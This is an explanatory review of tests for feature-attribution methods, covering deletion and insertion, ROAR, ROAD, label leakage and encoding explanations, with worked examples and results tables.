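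Picard and colleagues also try to prove that, even for a linear model, the best method depends on how the test removes features. They are right that if the test fills in zeros, the best methods are those that rank features by wᵢxᵢ, such as occlusion and integrated gradients with a zero baseline. They also claim that if the test adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature, the best methods are those that rank features by wᵢ alone, such as the plain gradient.

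The second claim seems backwards. This noise adds 0.5 on average, so it raises the output most when it is added to the feature with the largest coefficient. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 1), following the gradient means adding noise to x₁ first, which gives average outputs of 4 and then 4.5, for a score of 8.5. The opposite order gives 3.5 and then 4.5, for a better score of 8.

The proof also differs from the experiments, which replaced pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them. Replacing pixel i lowers a linear output by wᵢ(xᵢ − ½) on average, so a baseline of ½ (mid-grey) gives the best ranking. At the input (0.6, 1), the same function has attributions of (1.2, 1) with a zero baseline and (0.2, 0.5) with a mid-grey one, so the order of the features reverses. Picard and colleagues' broader conclusion therefore still holds despite the error.

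Insertion looked more reliable at first, because its rankings for ResNet50 changed little between schemes. The researchers then measured how far each partly restored image was from the training data, by comparing the network's internal activations for that image with those for the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, while 80% of the deletion score came from images still fairly close to it. Insertion seems to reward whichever method gets back to images like the training data fastest. Its rankings agree because all the schemes start from images unlike the training data, so the agreement is not evidence that the rankings are right.

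Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score doesn't fix this either. Blücher and colleagues proposed this combination as a more consistent measure after testing it on six attribution methods. Picard and colleagues tried it with 12 methods and 10 schemes, and the ranking of methods still depended on the scheme. They suspect that the earlier tests looked stable because none of the schemes used in them removed much information.

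### Removing information without creating strange images

An image made entirely of replacement pixels should give the network no reason to prefer any class, but Picard and colleagues found that ResNet50 confidently assigned a class to most of these images. If a network gives one of 1,000 equally common classes a probability of 0.9, for example, its prediction is about 8.5 bits from the label frequencies, out of a possible 9.97. Replacing only part of an image can also supply evidence for a class. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian, 2023) cites a finding by Jain and colleagues that masking random square patches makes such networks more likely to predict a maze or a crossword.

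Picard and colleagues want a replacement to remove information, which they measure by how far the network's logits fall, and to produce images that stay close to the training distribution. None of the existing schemes did well on both. Those that removed more information also produced images further from the training distribution.

A generative model can fill the gap with something realistic, but this can make the test penalise a correct attribution. Their counterexample is a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow in the background. A correct attribution ranks the snow first, so the test removes it, and the generative model uses the rest of the scene to fill the snow back in. The classifier's output hardly changes, so the correct attribution gets a bad score. They conclude that the replacement should depend on the model being explained but not on the image.

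They construct such a replacement with feature visualisation, a technique for generating an image that produces chosen activations in a network:

1. Break the image down into frequencies, and fix the strength of each frequency at its average in the dataset.
2. Adjust only the phases, which determine where the light and dark parts of each frequency fall.
3. Continue until the activations that enter the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible.

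If the inputs to the last layer are all zero, the logits equal that layer's biases, which don't depend on the image. Picard and colleagues optimised images towards this state for nine networks and found that the results looked very different, so an image that is empty for one network may not be empty for another. On ResNet50, they report that using these images as the replacement removed information more efficiently than existing replacements while staying closer to the training distribution. They acknowledge that the optimisation may not find the best image.

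Their comparison favours the new replacement, however, because both measures depend on the activations that the method sets to zero. Setting these activations to zero fixes the logits and, as the researchers point out, also limits the distance to the nearest training image. The biases also needn't be neutral in any of the senses discussed earlier. More importantly, a good score on these two conditions doesn't show that the test now ranks attribution methods correctly.

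### Retraining the model

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) deals with strange inputs by training a network on them. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) replace the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with a constant, train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy indicates a better ranking.

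An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates* (2018), explains the reason for retraining. A constant counts as uninformative only if it occurs in the training data and is independent of the label, and a network that has never seen the constant can't have learned to ignore it. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images reduced the original network's accuracy to 0.5%, but a network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels held enough information for much higher accuracy, so most of the original network's drop came from unfamiliar inputs.

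The researchers ran the test on three image collections, the largest with 1.28 million training images. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation (a variant that passes only positive signals back through the network) and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. Of the methods they tried, only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared did better. Both compute attributions for several noisy copies of an image. VarGrad then takes the variance of those attributions, and SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares.

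The researchers compared only one version of integrated gradients, with a black baseline, against other methods. The example images that illustrate the method have the mean colour in place of the removed pixels. This apparently poor result for integrated gradients therefore doesn't show whether another baseline would have done better.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. In the copied-feature example, the model reads only X₁, so an attribution that gives X₁ all the credit is correct. But after the test removes X₁, a new model can use the copy and be just as accurate, so the attribution gets the worst possible score. *Rethinking explanation evaluation under the retraining scheme* also reports that ROAR's results often contradict theory.

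### The shape of the hole

Even when a constant is independent of the label, its position in the image can reveal the label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution*, give the example of a network that has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution ranks the object's pixels first, so the test replaces them with the constant. A new network trained on the altered images can still answer correctly from the position of the replaced pixels. Because its accuracy doesn't fall, the test gives the good attribution a bad score.

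Let M be the mask, which records which pixels the test removed, and let Z be the image after the test has filled the holes. Rong and colleagues split the information that Z carries about the label into three parts:

I(Z;Y) = I(Y;Z|M) + I(Y;M) − I(Y;M|Z)

The identity follows from calculating the information that Z and M together give about Y in two ways. Starting with the mask gives I(Y;M) + I(Y;Z|M), and starting with the image gives I(Y;Z) + I(Y;M|Z). Setting these equal and rearranging gives the identity.

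The first term on the right is the information in the filled-in image beyond what the mask contains, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask would still add for someone who has already seen the filled-in image, so it is zero if the holes are plainly visible.

In the left-or-right example, the pixels left after the object is removed show only background, so the first term is 0 bits. Both labels are equally common, so the mask carries 1 bit. If the holes are visible, the third term is 0, and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the test fills the holes so well that every image shows the same background, nobody can recover the mask from the image. The third term is then 1 bit, and the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, as it should be.

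Rong and colleagues measured the leak on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and three smoothed versions of each. For one of the smoothed versions of integrated gradients, a network given only the masks, without the pixel values, identified the class with almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs. A small network could also identify almost perfectly which pixels a test had filled with a constant colour, so the third term was close to zero and did little to cancel the leak.

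Their remedy, noisy linear filling-in, makes the holes harder to see. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. Some of those neighbours are usually missing too, so the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled-in pixels by their exact averages.

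To see whether this helped, they compared the ranking of the eight methods when the test removed the most relevant pixels first with the ranking when it removed the least relevant first. They also compared the rankings with and without retraining. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Constant colour | Noisy linear filling-in |
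|---|---|---|
| Most and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.09 | 0.59 |
| Most and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.05 | 0.95 |

(The paper's text gives the first figure as −0.05, which doesn't change the conclusion.) Since retraining now hardly affected the ranking, Rong and colleagues recommend skipping it. Their test, ROAD, took 42 seconds for one attribution method, compared with about 100 minutes for ROAR.

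The large improvement shows that the choice of filling caused much of the earlier disagreement. It doesn't show that the new rankings are correct, because tests that use the same filling method can agree and still share its bias. A pixel in a smooth patch barely changes when it is replaced with the average of its neighbours or when the image is blurred. ROAD could therefore favour attributions with a blurred baseline. Rong and colleagues don't test this, since they compare attribution methods and not baselines.

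The husky example illustrates the opposite objection. Rong and colleagues object to filling that a network can recognise, as it can with a constant colour, because it gives away the mask. Picard and colleagues object to filling that uses the rest of the image, as a generative model does, because it can restore what the test was meant to remove. Realistic filling is less of a worry when the network is retrained, because simple averaging can't add information about the label beyond what the remaining pixels and the mask already contain. Without retraining, as in ROAD, the filling puts snow back into the original network's input.

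### Explanations that use the true label

Some attributions leak the label before any test begins. A method such as integrated gradients explains the score for one chosen class, and researchers often choose the true one. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that the highest-ranked features can then predict the label better than all the features together.

For example, let the label Y be 0 or 1 with equal probability. Feature X₁ equals Y with probability 0.75, and feature X₂ is an independent coin toss. The best prediction from both features assigns probability 0.75 to the label that equals X₁, and its average log loss is 0.811 bits.

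If we instead explain the probability of the true label, with the average prediction of 0.5 as the reference, X₁ gets +0.25 when it matches the label and −0.25 when it doesn't, while X₂ always gets 0. A test that keeps only the top-ranked feature then keeps X₁ in the three-quarters of cases where it matches the label, and predicting from its value gives a loss of 0.415 bits. In the remaining quarter, the test keeps X₂, which is a coin toss, and the loss is 1 bit. The average loss is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.561 bits, so one feature appears to predict the label better than two.

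The explanation did this by hiding X₁ whenever X₁ was misleading, which was possible only because it depended on the label. If an explanation depends on the input alone, the data processing inequality applies, and the selected features can't be more informative than the whole input. In this example, explaining the predicted class instead of the label always selects X₁, and the loss returns to 0.811 bits.

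Using the predicted class stops the leak on average but can still mislead in individual cases. Jethani and colleagues describe a doctor who has time to read only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes. The model predicts a 52% risk of death, and the highlights include the evidence for death but omit the almost equally strong evidence against it.

They tested for the leak on electrocardiograms, photographs of the retina and hospital discharge notes. First they trained an evaluation model on inputs with random parts masked, so that it learned to predict the label from any subset of features. Then they gave it more and more of each method's top-ranked features and recorded how much probability it gave to the true label. On all three datasets, for many of the seven methods that explain a single class, the model gave the true label more probability when it saw only some of the features than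 when it saw all of them.

An evaluation model that handles small subsets better than large ones would produce the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, Jethani and colleagues built attribution methods that never use the true label. On two of the datasets, these methods scored slightly above the full input. That excess must be estimation error, because the data processing inequality rules out a real gain. The methods that used the label exceeded the full input by more, so leakage was probably the main cause of their excess.

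The new methods compute Shapley values for a set function that considers every class at once:

v(S) = −D( p(Y|x) ‖ p(Y|x_S) )

This value is zero when all the features are known. When none are known, it is minus the divergence of p(Y|x) from the label frequencies p(Y). By completeness, the attributions sum to the difference between these two values, D(p(Y|x)‖p(Y)), which is the amount of information the input carries about the label. The label frequencies are the reference, so no one has to find a neutral input.

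Jethani and colleagues then repeated the comparison, this time using the older methods to explain the predicted class. The score is the average log-likelihood of the true label over all subset sizes, so values closer to zero are better.

| Method | Electrocardiograms | Retinal photographs | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP-KL (all classes) | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| SHAP-KL (all classes) | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
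| Integrated gradients | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| SHAP | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |

Integrated gradients ranked second of ten methods on the retinal photographs and second to last on the electrocardiograms, so a good result on one kind of data is weak evidence of a good result on another. On the discharge notes, the methods differed too little to rank.

Any test that adds features in a single fixed order also has trouble with interactions. Jethani and colleagues consider a case in which X₁ and X₂ together determine the label but reveal little separately, while X₃ alone is almost enough. X₃ is then the best single feature, but X₁ and X₂ are the best pair. No single ranking can put X₃ first and also have X₁ and X₂ as its top two.

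They accept class-specific explanations for some purposes. For example, explaining the same class for every molecule is the right way to find the parts of a molecule that stop bacteria from growing. They leave open how to evaluate such explanations.

### Selections that reveal the label

An explanation can reveal the label even if it never uses the true label. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) imagine an explanation that highlights a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a cold is likely. Neither feature is related to the diagnosis, but anyone who knows the pattern can tell the diagnosis from which feature is highlighted. They also cite a case from *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), in which a trained explanation method selected a single black background pixel of a handwritten digit, and that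 pixel predicted the digit with over 90% accuracy.

Under their definition, an explanation is encoding if someone who knows the values of the selected features could predict the label better by also knowing that the explanation selected exactly those features for this input. An explanation that always selects the same features can't be encoding, because its selection gives no information about the label.

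Their main example has three coin tosses, a, b and c. When c is 1, the label has a 90% chance of matching a, and when c is 0, it has a 90% chance of matching b. The explanation shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c. The explanation encodes because its choice between a and b reveals c.

ROAR gives this explanation a perfect score. Once the test removes the only toss that matters, the other two contain no information about the label, so the retrained model can't do better than chance. But a user wouldn't learn from the explanation that c matters.

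A test called EVAL-X, introduced in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, does somewhat better. It asks how well an evaluation model predicts the label from the selected values alone, without knowing why the explanation selected them. A model that sees only a gives the matching label a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. The possible explanations then have these average losses:

| Features shown | Encoding? | Loss in bits |
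|---|---|---|
| c, and whichever of a and b matters | No | 0.469 |
| Whichever of a and b matters | Yes | 0.637 |
| Always a | No | 0.881 |

The best explanation ranks first, as it should. But if the user can see only one feature, the encoding explanation ranks above the one that always shows a. Such limits are common because explanations are often meant to reduce what someone has to look at. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that EVAL-X is also easy to game. One method in the paper uses only the model's predicted labels to pick words by how strongly they are associated with the label being signaled. It went undetected with selections of 10 to 100 tokens.

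Puli and colleagues propose a score, STRIPE-X, which starts from EVAL-X and subtracts a penalty for encoding. The penalty is a weight times the information that the selection itself adds about the label once the selected values are known. In the coin example, this information is 0.147 bits. With their weight of 20, the penalty is 2.94 bits, and the encoding explanation scores −0.637 − 2.94 = −3.57, below the −0.881 for always showing a. They prove that a large enough weight makes any explanation that encodes score below any that doesn't.

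The test images each had four patches, two showing animals and two showing colours. One of the colours determined which animal supplied the label. Higher scores are better in every column, and predicting from the label frequencies alone would score −0.69 on the last two tests.

| What the explanation shows | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal that counts | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
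| Always the same animal patch | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the animal that counts | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

REAL-X, an existing method that learns which features to select, chose the animal that counts but not the colour in every image. Jethani and colleagues had classed REAL-X among the methods that respect the whole label distribution, and it scored best on their electrocardiograms. A method that avoids the true label can therefore still make selections that carry information about it.

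Puli and colleagues found the same fault in Llama 3, a language model. They gave it short reviews with one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the film, and some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the two. They asked the model for the sentiment and every word it was based on. For over 70% of the reviews, Llama selected the right adjective but left out the closing sentence that determined which adjective was right.

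STRIPE-X depends on models that estimate these probabilities, and Puli and colleagues warn that bad estimates can lead to bad scores, especially with a large weight. A more important limitation for choosing a baseline is that the score applies to a subset of features, so a researcher must first turn the attributions into a subset, for example by taking the top ten. Two baselines that produce the same subset get the same score, even if their attributions have different sums.

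### Comparing baselines with these tests

Deletion and insertion are fair tests of attribution methods that use the same baseline. Suppose integrated gradients and sampled Shapley values both divide f(x) − f(b) among the features, where b is the baseline. Deleting features by setting them to their values in b shows which method better identifies the features that drive that difference. If one method uses a different baseline, the same test mostly measures how close each method's baseline is to b.

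A researcher can guard against this by repeating the test with several kinds of filling, none of which matches any of the baselines. A baseline that performs best with all of them has better support than one that performs best with only one, at least as a way to rank features. The instability that Picard and colleagues found suggests that such baselines may be rare. Training a network on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did, would also show how much of a retraining result could come from the shape of the removed regions.

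Tests that use only the ranking of features can't detect whether a baseline is neutral. For f = x₁ + x₂ at the input (3, 1), the attributions are (3, 1) against the baseline (0, 0) and (−1, −3) against (4, 4). Both rank x₁ above x₂, so these tests give them the same score, even though the features raise the output relative to the first baseline and lower it relative to the second. Similarly, the sign of the total attribution for the lender's applicant depended on whether the reference was the label frequencies or the threshold for a loan.

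Artificial data avoids the problem of filling in, because the researcher decides which features matter. It can reveal when an explanation leaves out c in the coin example, or credits a feature the label doesn't depend on. But knowing which features matter doesn't determine how much credit each should get for a given input. Even though the spam filter's formula is known exactly, the link gets 2 if the baseline is an email without a link and 0 if the baseline is an email with one.
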